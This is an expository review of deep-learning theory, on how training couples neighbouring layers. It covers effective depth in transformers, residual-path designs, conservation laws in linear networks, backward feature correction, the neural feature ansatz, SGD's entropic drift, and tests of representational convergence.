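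Deeper models do not seem to use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. Csordás and colleagues used linear maps to predict the activity of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from that of a 1.5-billion-weight one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compared Qwen models with 28 to 64 layers and found that the share of effective layers stayed roughly constant. The share did not rise when models were trained for long reasoning or given harder problems.

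The size of that share depends on the measure. In the 64-layer base model, on school maths problems, Hu and colleagues put the end of the effective layers at layer 46 when they looked for where layers start to strengthen existing features, and at layer 59 when they looked for where the most likely next tokens begin to match the final answer. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

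*Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) gives evidence that layers do not work independently. In the two-block expansion, the second block's update is g₂(h₁ + g₁(h₁)), but without the first block it would be g₂(h₁). The paper measures the difference, called here the joint component, which exists only when both blocks are present, and extends the calculation to groups of up to six adjacent layers. In one 24-layer model, the joint component grew during training from 0.35 to 0.62 times the size of the last layer's update for pairs, and from 0.02 to 0.98 times for groups of six.

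Subtracting the joint component also damaged predictions more than subtracting a random change of the same size, in all 35 comparisons across seven models. Late layers could still be weak, because in the 24-layer model the joint computation was concentrated in a band of fairly early layers. But the shallow-path picture is incomplete for trained transformers. Short paths may carry most of the signal when the branches are small, but training builds computations that need several layers together.

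The training objective may matter as well as the architecture. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on maths problems, some to predict both the question and the answer, and others to predict only the answer. The models that predicted only the answer used more of their layers on it. The comparison rests on a few examples, but it suggests that normalisation is not the whole explanation.

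### Redesigning the residual path

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer *l* by 1/√*l*, which slows the growth of the residual stream. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50. In a small model, removing deep layers did more damage with the scaling than without it, as expected if those layers contribute more.

Other designs change the identity path itself. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, which a learned matrix mixes at each layer. The direct path then becomes a product of mixing matrices, and the problem of compounding factors returns. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025, *mHC*) measured this in a 27-billion-weight DeepSeek model with four streams. The product amplified signals by up to 3,000 times, and the loss jumped about 12,000 steps into training.

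Their manifold-constrained version, mHC, allows only mixing matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and *cmHC* (2026) explains that such a matrix cannot amplify the signal. A product of these matrices cannot amplify it either. The training program meets the constraint only approximately, and the largest gain was about 1.6. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections. Xie and colleagues report stability, loss and benchmark scores, which do not show whether the deep layers contribute more.

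In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the outputs of earlier layers separate and let each layer take a weighted average of them, with learned weights that depend on the input. In a model with 48 billion parameters, this made the sizes of outputs and gradients more uniform across depth. A block version reduces the overhead by grouping layers together and averaging over the groups.

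*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs at about 400 million weights; deeper networks were narrower to keep the total the same. It also skipped or swapped layers in the last three quarters of the 32-layer networks. The table gives the loss at two depths, the share of layer pairs in which skipping one layer changed the other's update by more than 45 per cent, and the share in which swapping the two changed the loss by more than 15 per cent.

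| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong effect of skipping | Strong effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Attention Residuals (full version) | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

All these networks learned from exact gradients of the same kind of loss on the same data, so the differences come from the architecture. Ordinary Pre-LN networks got worse as they were made deeper and narrower, while the other two kept improving up to 70 layers. LayerNorm Scaling did not show this benefit, and its late layers rarely had strong effects on each other. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that LayerNorm Scaling makes deep layers more useful. Evidently, a method can lower the loss without making extra depth worthwhile.

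The advantage of hyper-connections is also less certain at larger sizes. One run with 500 million weights had exploding gradients, and at 1.6 billion weights hyper-connections showed no clear gain from depth, whereas Attention Residuals still improved with depth. Wang and colleagues also found that removing single layers harmed the hyper-connection network about as much as the Pre-LN one, so stronger interaction between layers did not make each layer indispensable.

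The stable version, mHC, performed best at 24 layers and did not improve with more. Repeated averaging may explain this. Suppose two streams hold the values 10 and 0, and each layer mixes them in the proportions 70 to 30. They become 7 and 3, then 5.8 and 4.2. The total stays at 10, but the difference is multiplied by 0.4 at each layer and is about 0.001 after ten layers. Wang and colleagues found that mHC's four streams do point in nearly the same direction in deeper layers, which leaves those layers with fewer distinct routes to earlier results.

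## How joint training ties the layers to each other

Throughout training, a change in any layer alters the next update of every other layer. The smallest example is a single hidden unit, whose incoming weights belong to one layer and whose outgoing weights belong to the next.

### The coupling at one unit

A hidden unit *j* has incoming weights wⱼᵢ from the units below and outgoing weights wₖⱼ to the units above. For one example and a step of size ε, gradient descent changes them by

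Δwⱼᵢ = −ε f′(xⱼ) (Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ) yᵢ

Δwₖⱼ = −ε δₖ yⱼ

In the first equation, the outgoing weights scale the update to the incoming weights. If the error signals above stay the same, doubling all the outgoing weights doubles the update, and setting them to zero stops it. In the second equation, the unit's activity yⱼ, which depends on the incoming weights, scales the update to the outgoing weights. What a unit detects and where it sends its output therefore develop together. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of feature learning on these two equations. Its simplest case is a network without activation functions, where the equations have exact solutions.

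### The strongest pattern comes first

In a deep linear network, each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. A single weight matrix could compute the same function as the whole network, but training is still complicated because the layers' matrices are multiplied together. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys what is known about this training.

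Suppose a network with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, is trained with a squared-error loss on inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength (its singular value). In housing data, one mode might link a house's overall size to its price and heating cost.

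For a mode of strength *s*, let *a* be the strength with which W₁ picks up the input direction and *b* the strength with which W₂ passes it to the output direction. The network reproduces the mode with strength *ab*. If the weights start out lined up with the modes, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each layer again sets the gain on the other, and growth stops when *ab* reaches *s*. If *a* and *b* start equal, their product *m* follows

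m(t) = s / (1 + (s/m₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

where m₀ is its starting value. With m₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 gets halfway to its final value at time 1.33. A mode of strength 1 has by then reached only 1.4 per cent of its final value, and it doesn't get halfway until time 3.45.

This order comes from training both layers. A single weight matrix can compute the same functions and has the same loss, but its modes follow dm/dt = s − m, so every mode gets halfway to its target *s* at time 0.69. If W₂ is frozen in the two-layer network, *ab* approaches *s* at the rate *b*², which does not depend on *s*. The layers amplify each other's growth only when both train, and stronger modes are then learned faster.

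With *D* matrices of equal strength, the equation becomes

dm/dt = D m^(2−2/D) (s − m)

At m = 0.001 and s = 1, the mode grows at a relative rate of 2 per unit of time with two matrices and 0.3 with three. Each mode therefore takes longer to appear in a deeper network. Wendin and Altafini describe the loss during training as nearly flat for stretches, with a sharp drop each time the network learns another mode. They add that this happens only when the weights start near zero. With larger starting weights, the network learns all the modes at once, and faster.

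### What training conserves

Write R for the part of the correlation matrix that the network doesn't yet reproduce. Gradient flow changes W₁ at the rate W₂ᵀR and W₂ at the rate RW₁ᵀ. It follows that W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ both change at the rate

W₂ᵀRW₁ᵀ + W₁RᵀW₂

so the difference between them stays constant. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, state the general law, which they credit to Arora, Cohen and Hazan. In a linear network of any depth, Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ − WₗWₗᵀ keeps its starting value for every pair of neighbouring layers. The law holds for any smooth loss, so it comes from the multiplied layers and the joint gradient updates, whatever the objective.

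Layers are balanced when this conserved difference is zero. Balanced layers all have the same singular values, and the output directions of one layer line up with the input directions of the next. Each mode then passes through the network without mixing with the others, so if each of three layers doubles a mode, the network multiplies it by 8. Small starting weights make the layers nearly balanced. If the singular values start around 0.01, the conserved difference is around 0.0001, which is negligible once the singular values have grown to around 1.

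In the chain of three weights, the conserved quantities are differences between squared weights. With starting weights of 0.5, 2 and 1,

w₂² − w₁² = 4 − 0.25 = 3.75

The step of size 0.1 moved the weights to 0.9, 2.1 and 1.2, so the difference is now

w₂² − w₁² = 4.41 − 0.81 = 3.60

A gradient step of size ε changes each squared weight by −2ε times the product of the weight and its gradient, plus ε² times the squared gradient. Here ε is 0.1 and the product is −2 for all three weights, so the first term adds 0.4 to every square and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The second term adds 0.16 to w₁² and 0.01 to w₂², so w₂² − w₁² falls by 0.15. Ten steps of size 0.01 would shift this difference by only about 0.01.

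Infinitely many sets of three weights multiply to the target of 3. Under gradient flow, the chain can reach only one of them from its starting point, about 1.02, 2.19 and 1.34, because of the conserved differences. Training the first weight alone would have given 1.5, 2 and 1.

The law also determines which layer changes sign when w₃ starts at −1. The difference w₃² − w₁² stays at 0.75, so w₃² cannot fall below 0.75 and w₃ stays negative. For the same reason, w₂ stays positive. So w₁ has to cross zero, and the weights end at about −1.02, 2.19 and −1.34. The starting sizes of the weights, which are unrelated to the task, therefore determine what each layer contributes.

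### How later layers repair earlier features

Nonlinear layers can build complicated features out of simple ones, which creates a difficulty that linear networks don't have. If an early layer trains before the later ones have learned anything, it has to fit the whole target by itself, and it may distort its simple features to imitate complicated ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that joint training removes such distortions. Their example is a network of units that square their totals, with the target

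x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally the lower layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a higher layer would reuse the result in the last term. But when that term is multiplied out, it contains pieces such as 0.1x₃⁴ and 0.2x₁⁴x₃². Lower layers that train alone can reduce their error by bringing in x₃, and they might settle on

(x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

If training then freezes these layers, every layer built on them inherits the mistake. When all layers train together instead, the higher layer gradually learns the complicated term and so removes it from the remaining error. Including x₃ in the lower layers' features then no longer reduces the error, and those features move back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

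Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a variant of gradient descent can learn a class of such layered functions with data and computation that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. Kernel methods, which fit a fixed set of features, and two-layer networks need data and computation that grow much faster. The proof assumes that each level of the target function contributes much less than the level before it, and that the number of layers grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of inputs. That double logarithm is about 2.6 for a million inputs, so the theorem's networks become deep only as the number of inputs goes to infinity. Allen-Zhu and Li also give reasons to expect layer-by-layer training to fail on these functions, but they don't prove that it does.

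They also looked for the effect in AlexNet, an image classifier. They first trained only the first layer for 80 passes through the data, with the second to fifth layers frozen, until its features stopped improving. They then trained all the layers for another 120 passes, and the first layer's features improved again. The first layer received gradients in both phases, but in the first phase they came through untrained later layers. A complete backward signal was therefore not enough by itself. The evidence consists of pictures of the features, so it doesn't measure how much the correction contributed to accuracy.

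### A theory of backward coupling

Backward feature correction explains how lower features can improve, but it gives no formula for which features the later layers will favour. Dandi and colleagues derive one by adding feedback to a simpler forward-only model.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) introduces the forward model, Neural Low-Degree Filtering or Neural LoFi, which builds a network one layer at a time. For each new layer, it multiplies the label by the activity of each unit in the layer below, and by the product of the activities of each pair of those units, then averages each result over the examples. It keeps the directions in which these averages are strongest and spreads them over the new layer's units with random weights. It fits the output weights last, and nothing a later layer learns can affect an earlier one.

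This corresponds to the stage of training when the later layers still have tiny random weights and a unit's gain is the same for every example. Once the later layers have learned something, the gain differs between examples, and the theory of backward coupling starts from that difference.

With one output, the error signal at an upper unit *k* is again the global error times the unit's influence, gₖ. Early in training the predictions are close to zero, so the error depends only on the label. If the weights are small and the activation function is smooth, each unit also behaves almost linearly. The two update equations for a unit then become

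dw_in/dt = c Aᵀ w_out

dw_out/dt = c A w_in

where w_in and w_out are the lists of incoming and outgoing weights, *c* is a constant, and A is the cross-layer correlation matrix:

Aₖᵢ = average over examples of (label × gₖ × yᵢ)

An entry is large when the activity of lower unit *i*, multiplied by the influence of upper unit *k*, tends to match the label. Each mode of A pairs a feature in the lower layer with a response in the upper layer. Let *a* be the amount of the lower feature in a unit's incoming weights and *b* the amount of the upper response in its outgoing weights. For a mode of strength *s*,

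da/dt = c s b

db/dt = c s a

The sum *a* + *b* grows exponentially, while the difference *a* − *b* shrinks at the same rate. If a unit starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, then *a* is 10.07 and *b* is 10.02 when *cst* reaches 3. The outgoing weights, which started with none of the upper response, now contain almost as much of it as the incoming weights contain of the lower feature.

Dandi and colleagues prove this for a single unit in an otherwise frozen network, starting from very small weights and for a limited time, so the theorem describes how coupling begins. They also derive equations for how the features, couplings and output change together in a three-layer version with continuous updates.

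The strongest mode is the pair of features whose product correlates best with the label, within limits on how complex each feature can be. Neither feature has to predict the label alone. Suppose two independent features are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label is +1 when they match and −1 otherwise. Each feature has zero correlation with the label, but their product equals it. In Dandi and colleagues' example, a fur-texture feature strengthens the response of an eye or ear detector where fur is present.

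They turn the theory into a procedure called BackLoFi, which takes no gradient steps. It starts from a finished Neural LoFi network and works down from the top. At each pair of neighbouring layers it does the following:

1. It computes the matrix A and selects the strongest modes.
2. It adds their lower features to the weights of the earlier layer.
3. It recomputes that layer's activity and correlates it with the label multiplied by each upper response.
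4. It uses these correlations as new weights in the later layer.

At the bottom it refits the output weights, and it can then repeat the whole sweep.

### A feature that forward learning misses

To show what feedback can add, Dandi and colleagues constructed a task they call the deep staircase. The input is 100 random numbers. The first level of the task consists of 16 quadratic features, which are weighted sums of squares and products of the inputs. Six of them are visible to forward learning and ten are hidden. The second level computes two numbers, Q and Z, from the visible features, and a sign S, either +1 or −1, from the hidden ones. Apart from a final rescaling, the label is

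tanh((Q + ZS)/√2 + 0.5)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

The hidden features affect the label only through the product ZS. In the idealised version that Dandi and colleagues analyse, Z is equally likely to be positive or negative, so ZS has the same distribution whether S is +1 or −1. The label alone then contains no information about the hidden features. Multiplying it by lower-layer activity and averaging gives zero, however many examples there are, and transforming the label first doesn't help.

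Forward learning finds the visible features and, from them, Q and Z. The fitted upper layers then produce an output that depends partly on Z². BackLoFi multiplies the label by the derivative of Z², which is proportional to Z. This turns the term ZS into Z²S, which no longer averages out, so the lower layer can detect the hidden features. This mechanism depends on details of the task. With an offset of zero instead of 0.5, the leading Z² term would vanish.

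By their calculations, the visible features should become detectable with about 100,000 examples and the hidden ones with about a million. The second figure depends on an assumption they don't prove, that the useful mode stays separate from the other modes of A. In the experiments, both methods recovered the visible features, but only BackLoFi also recovered the hidden ones. With gradient descent, there was a similar gap in prediction error between training two hidden layers together and training them one after the other. Each result is an average of only two runs.

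Dandi and colleagues designed the task to make forward learning fail, so their result doesn't show how often natural data contain such features. The experiment also used only the modified labels, without the paired change to the outgoing weights, so it supports the claim about feedback more directly than the claim about paired growth.

### Animals and vehicles

Dandi and colleagues also tested the full procedure on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where the task was to tell animals from vehicles. The table gives the test error after training on 50,000 images.

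| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| Neural LoFi, forward only | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| BackLoFi | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Full joint training by gradient descent reached 9.5 per cent on the fully connected network, so BackLoFi closed 1.2 points of the 2.8-point gap between forward learning and joint training. The remaining gap would probably have been larger with longer training, because gradient descent was still improving when it stopped after 3,000 steps.

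BackLoFi did better relative to gradient descent when there was less data. It matched gradient descent on the fully connected network with up to 5,000 images and was two points ahead on the convolutional network with 500 images. The convolutional BackLoFi network trained on 5,000 images came within 0.15 points of the forward-only network trained on 50,000.

The useful feedback was also simple. BackLoFi worked about as well when the later layers passed down only a few numbers per image as when they passed down the exact sensitivities. In the fully connected network, repeated sweeps chose almost the same lower-layer directions, with an overlap above 97 per cent. However, the task used a single yes-or-no label, and such tasks may need less feedback than most.

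Dandi and colleagues selected BackLoFi's settings by test error, which favoured the method, and its gain over forward learning disappeared when they used a common scale for the new outgoing weights instead of adjusting each one. Their image networks use rectifiers, which the theorem on paired growth does not cover. Two networks with similar error rates may have learned different features, so these results do not establish that gradient descent and BackLoFi find the same features.

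### What survives in ordinary networks

Part of the conservation law carries over to rectifiers. In the two update equations at the start, multiply each weight's change by the weight itself and add up the results. The incoming weights give

−ε xⱼ f′(xⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

and the outgoing weights give

−ε yⱼ Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

For a rectifier without a bias, xⱼf′(xⱼ) equals yⱼ whether the unit is on or off, so the two sums are equal. Under gradient flow, the sum of the unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights therefore stays constant. This does not hold for an S-shaped unit, because xⱼf′(xⱼ) and yⱼ differ.

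Nyström (2026) notes in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* that this unit-level law still holds in bias-free networks of this kind, but the full matrix law may not. The matrix law also involves every pair of units in a layer, and it fails when one unit in a pair is active and the other is not. The unit-level law restricts only the sizes of a unit's weights, so it doesn't make the directions in neighbouring layers line up.

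The law still affects training. Doubling a rectifier's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the conserved difference, so the rescaled network learns differently from the original. Weight decay removes the conserved difference because it shrinks the larger set of weights faster.

Nyström also tested whether training aligns the directions that a layer's weights amplify most with the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. In small networks trained on synthetic data, training cut the error about a thousandfold but did not shrink the mismatch between the weights' directions and the pattern of active units. In the middle layers of deeper networks, the two sets of directions agreed fairly well, but only because large mismatches from different sources cancelled. Good agreement at one layer is therefore weak evidence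 that its neighbours are balanced.

Larger networks resemble the linear case even less. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked the weights of four networks through training: an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. For each pair of neighbouring matrices, Yunis measured how closely the main output directions of the first matched the main input directions of the second. These directions did not match at the start. A weak match appeared among the strongest directions soon after training began, then faded.

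The paired modes that Dandi and colleagues describe would produce this kind of match, because the same pattern of units grows in the output directions of one matrix and the input directions of the next. Their theorem covers only the start of training, which fits the timing Yunis observed. But it assumes very small starting weights, which these networks did not have. Yunis's measurements also do not show that paired growth caused the match.

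In all four networks, the larger singular values grew disproportionately, as the theory of linear networks predicts, even though neighbouring layers were barely aligned. Alignment is therefore not necessary for this pattern, and the theory's explanation does not carry over directly. The transformer's query and key matrices, which together determine how strongly one token draws on another, are a partial exception. They have no activation function between them and aligned more than other pairs, which fits the theory.

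Whether layers stay aligned also depends on the data. Yunis trained a fully connected network on images with either true or random labels, and it fitted both perfectly. With true labels, the middle layers aligned and stayed aligned, even without weight decay and despite the activation functions. With random labels, the alignment appeared early and then vanished. An image classifier and a speech recogniser showed the same contrast more weakly.

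## Which features gradient training selects

In the chain of three weights, the starting weights determine which of infinitely many solutions gradient flow reaches. Larger networks have far more freedom to vary their weights without changing their output. In a linear network, multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse changes the hidden activity but leaves the output the same for every input. With rectifiers, one can still multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

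The loss is equal at all these settings, so it can't determine which representation a network learns. That depends on the scale of the starting weights, how the network is parameterised, weight decay, and the noise in gradients from small batches.

### When features barely move

A network can fit its training data while its hidden features hardly change. In a toy network with output ab − c², the trainable weights *a* and *b* both start at the constant *c*, so the output starts at 0. The target is 1. The weights stay equal during training, so both end at √(c² + 1). If c = 10, they end at about 10.05, a change of 0.5%, but if c = 0.1, they end at about 1.005, ten times their starting value.

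Researchers call training lazy when the weights and hidden features barely change, as with c = 10, and call it feature learning when the representations change substantially.

In lazy training, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight stays almost constant, so these derivatives act as a fixed set of features. They define a similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w)

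where the sum runs over all weights *w* and the derivatives are those at the starting weights. With a squared-error loss on *n* examples, gradient flow then changes the prediction for an input *x* at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

With a fixed kernel, each training example corrects the prediction for *x* in proportion to its similarity to *x*. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a proof that networks with one hidden layer of rectifiers can behave this way. If the starting weights are suitable and the layer is wide enough, the network's predictions almost certainly stay as close as desired to the kernel's throughout training.

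The networks in this proof add up the contributions of *m* hidden units and divide by √m. With 10,000 units, the output changes by 1 if the average contribution changes by 0.01. If the network divides by *m* instead, the average contribution has to change by 1, whatever the width. Dividing by √m therefore makes very wide networks lazy, while dividing by *m* lets them keep learning features.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated what a single gradient step does to an infinitely wide linear network with the second scaling. Before the step, every layer has the same table K of similarities between training inputs as the raw data. After a step of size ε, the table for layer ℓ is

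K + c (Ky)(Ky)ᵀ, with c = ε² ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1) / 6n²

where *y* is the list of targets. Each entry of Ky adds up all the targets, weighted by how similar their inputs are to one example. Two examples become more similar if their entries have the same sign and less similar if the signs differ. The change is 5 times as large in the second layer as in the first, and 14 times as large in the third.

Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that learned features of this kind give no advantage over well-tuned regression on the original inputs when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The features do help when the inputs vary strongly along a direction that predicts the target well enough relative to the noise.

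Backpropagation gives every layer an exact gradient in both regimes, so a complete error signal is not enough to make a network learn new features.

### First-layer weights and sensitivity to inputs

One proposal for predicting the learned features relates the first layer's weights to how strongly the output depends on each input. It uses the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

A = average over examples of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

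Here ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, whereas training uses derivatives with respect to the weights. Suppose a network has two inputs but computes f = 4x₂, so only the second input affects the output. The gradient is (0, 4) everywhere, and the AGOP has 16 in the diagonal entry for x₂ and zeros elsewhere.

The neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024, states that after training

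W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ A^α

for some positive power α. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution. The diagonal of W₁ᵀW₁ contains the sum of the squared weights leaving each input, so in the example the first layer should have no weight on x₁. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed the relation in several kinds of network, including transformers. They proved it, with α = 1/2, for two-layer linear networks under gradient flow from balanced weights.

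Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the proof to linear networks with L layers, where the power is 1/L. For two layers,

A = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁

In a balanced network, W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, so W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ equals (W₁ᵀW₁)². Each further layer adds another factor of W₁ᵀW₁. In the example, the squared first-layer weights on x₂ should therefore sum to 16^(1/2) = 4 in a two-layer network and 16^(1/4) = 2 in a four-layer one.

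If the weights start unbalanced, weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially and the relation holds in the limit. Tansley and colleagues tested this on linear layers followed by a layer of rectifiers, with noise-free targets that varied along 5 directions of a 20-dimensional input. With five linear layers and weight decay, the cosine similarity between the two sides of the relation rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after. Because the similarity was already high before training, a value of 0.9 would be weak evidence for the ansatz. The relation took longer to emerge in deeper networks.

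In nonlinear networks, the relation can fail even when the fit is perfect. Suppose the target is the positive part of x₁ plus the positive part of x₂. A network with two rectifiers computes this exactly if each unit receives a different input with weight 1 and the network adds their outputs. W₁ᵀW₁ is then the identity matrix. The output's gradient is (1, 1) when both inputs are positive, (1, 0) when only x₁ is, (0, 1) when only x₂ is, and (0, 0) when neither is.

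If these four cases are equally common, the AGOP's diagonal entries are 1/2 and its off-diagonal entries are 1/4. Every positive power of this matrix also has positive off-diagonal entries, so none is proportional to the identity. A bias-free network of this size can compute the function in only one way, apart from rescaling or reordering its units.

Adding a third unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 0 makes the relation hold exactly, with α = 1, although this unit has no effect on the output. Whether the ansatz holds therefore depends on which of many networks computing the same function training reaches.

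The AGOP is also a poor guide to accuracy. Tansley and colleagues give a family of examples that includes the target x₂ + 0.1 cos(100x₁). A network that computes just x₂ is never wrong by more than 0.1, yet its AGOP entry for x₁ is 0 while the target's is about 50. The target's entry is large because the ripples, though small, are steep.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start instead from the condition that training has stopped. If weight decay adds λw to each weight's gradient, the two contributions must then cancel, so

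wⱼᵢ = −(1/λ) × average over examples of (δⱼ yᵢ)

The final weight between two units is proportional to the average product of the error signal at the upper unit and the activity at the lower unit. In five-layer rectifier networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, a relation derived from this condition generally fitted better than the ansatz. But every stationary point satisfies the condition, so it doesn't determine which one training reaches.

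### How gradient noise moves the weights

Gradient flow stops once it reaches a minimum. Most training instead uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes finite steps along gradients from small random batches. These gradients can keep the weights moving even where the average gradient is zero.

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, show this in a network with two weights and residual connections:

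f(x) = (1 + w₂)(1 + w₁)x

Here *a* = 1 + w₁ and *b* = 1 + w₂. Each label equals the input plus random noise, and the input and noise both have mean zero and variance one. The best function is therefore the identity, f(x) = x. Every pair (*a*, *b*) with *ab* = 1 computes it, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5).

At such a pair, the squared error on a single example still has a gradient of −2b × noise × x for *a* and −2a × noise × x for *b*. As in the chain of three weights, gradient flow would conserve a² − b², but a finite step of size ε also adds ε² times the squared gradient to each squared weight. On average, each step changes a² − b² by

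−4ε²(a² − b²)

Noise therefore gradually erases the difference, halving it about every 1,700 steps when ε = 0.01. In the experiments by Arditi and colleagues, the weights quickly reached the curve ab = 1, then drifted slowly along it to either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where they started.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, describe such drift in general terms. For small steps, SGD approximately follows gradient flow on an entropic loss:

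F = L + (ε/4) × average over batches of ‖g‖²

where L is the ordinary loss, including any weight decay, and *g* is a batch's gradient. They call the pull of the added term an entropic force, by analogy with forces in physics that arise from random motion. Among settings with equal loss, it moves the weights towards those with smaller batch gradients. In the two-weight network the average squared gradient on the curve is 4(a² + b²), which is 17 at (2, 0.5) and 8 at (1, 1).

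The theory predicts that rectifier networks develop balanced gradients across layers. Multiplying one layer's weights by *c* and dividing another's by *c* leaves the output unchanged. But it divides the first layer's gradient by *c* and multiplies the other's by *c*, and the sum of their squares is smallest when the two gradients are equally large. With a weight-decay penalty of γ times the sum of squared weights, every local minimum of F satisfies

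ε(G₁ − G₂) = 4γ(S₁ − S₂)

for any two layers, where G is a layer's average squared batch gradient and S is the sum of its squared weights. Without weight decay, the gradients balance. Under gradient flow with weight decay, the weights balance. Ordinary training combines finite steps with weight decay, so it generally ends with a compromise. A similar equation holds for the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit.

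These results include only the first-order effect of the step size, apply to training with one step size for all weights, and require exact symmetries such as this rescaling. Ziyin and colleagues tested them on a two-layer rectifier network trained to reproduce another network's outputs on images of digits. Gradient balance improved as the entropic term fell, but was unrelated to the loss. In an 18-layer image classifier, the gradients grew when the researchers first reduced the step size. The theory predicts this because smaller steps weaken the pull towards small gradients.

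### How training divides the identity function

Arditi and colleagues also trained the residual network on 16-dimensional inputs, where noise can affect how each layer stretches different directions. If the labels are equally noisy in every direction, the theory predicts that the first layer rotates or reflects the input and the second layer reverses this. If the noise is unequal, the first layer's singular value for each direction should be the fourth root of that direction's noise variance, so the layer should stretch a direction twice as much as another if its noise variance is 16 times as large. The solutions SGD found closely matched both predictions.

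This outcome conflicts with the neural feature ansatz. The network computes the identity function, so its AGOP is the identity matrix, and the ansatz requires the first layer to stretch all directions equally. The result doesn't contradict Tansley and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes gradient flow, and their main experiments had no label noise. But a first layer can evidently amplify a direction because that direction's labels are noisy, even though the output is no more sensitive to it than to other directions.

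Weight decay pulls the singular values towards 1, but the theory predicts that with unequal noise they don't reach 1 at any finite weight decay strength. In a three-layer network, the noise affects how the first and last layers stretch different directions, while the middle layer stretches all directions equally.

Parameterisation can change which solution training finds. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each residual weight matrix as a product of two matrices, the network could still represent the same functions, but its residual branches shrank to zero, even without weight decay. Each factor's gradient contains the other factor, so both gradients vanish when both factors are zero, as does the entropic term. The branches also collapsed in networks with rectifiers between the factors.

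Some of these experiments ran for up to two million steps, and all used fresh examples and a constant step size. The predictions were less accurate when the inputs and the label noise varied along different main directions. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge they don't yet know when the entropic loss correctly predicts what SGD will learn.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Testing it requires a measure of similarity that is unaffected by irrelevant differences, such as a rotation of all the activity in a layer.

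Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes a table of the similarities between each network's representations of every pair of test inputs, centres the two tables, and computes the cosine similarity between them. Neighbour overlap finds each input's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and measures the fraction that appear in both sets. It ignores exact distances, so two networks can have the same neighbours for every input and still have a low CKA.

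Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size distorts these comparisons. Wider networks get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. Studies also often report the score of the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which gives them more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network to see what scores arise by chance.

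When they applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, and find little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

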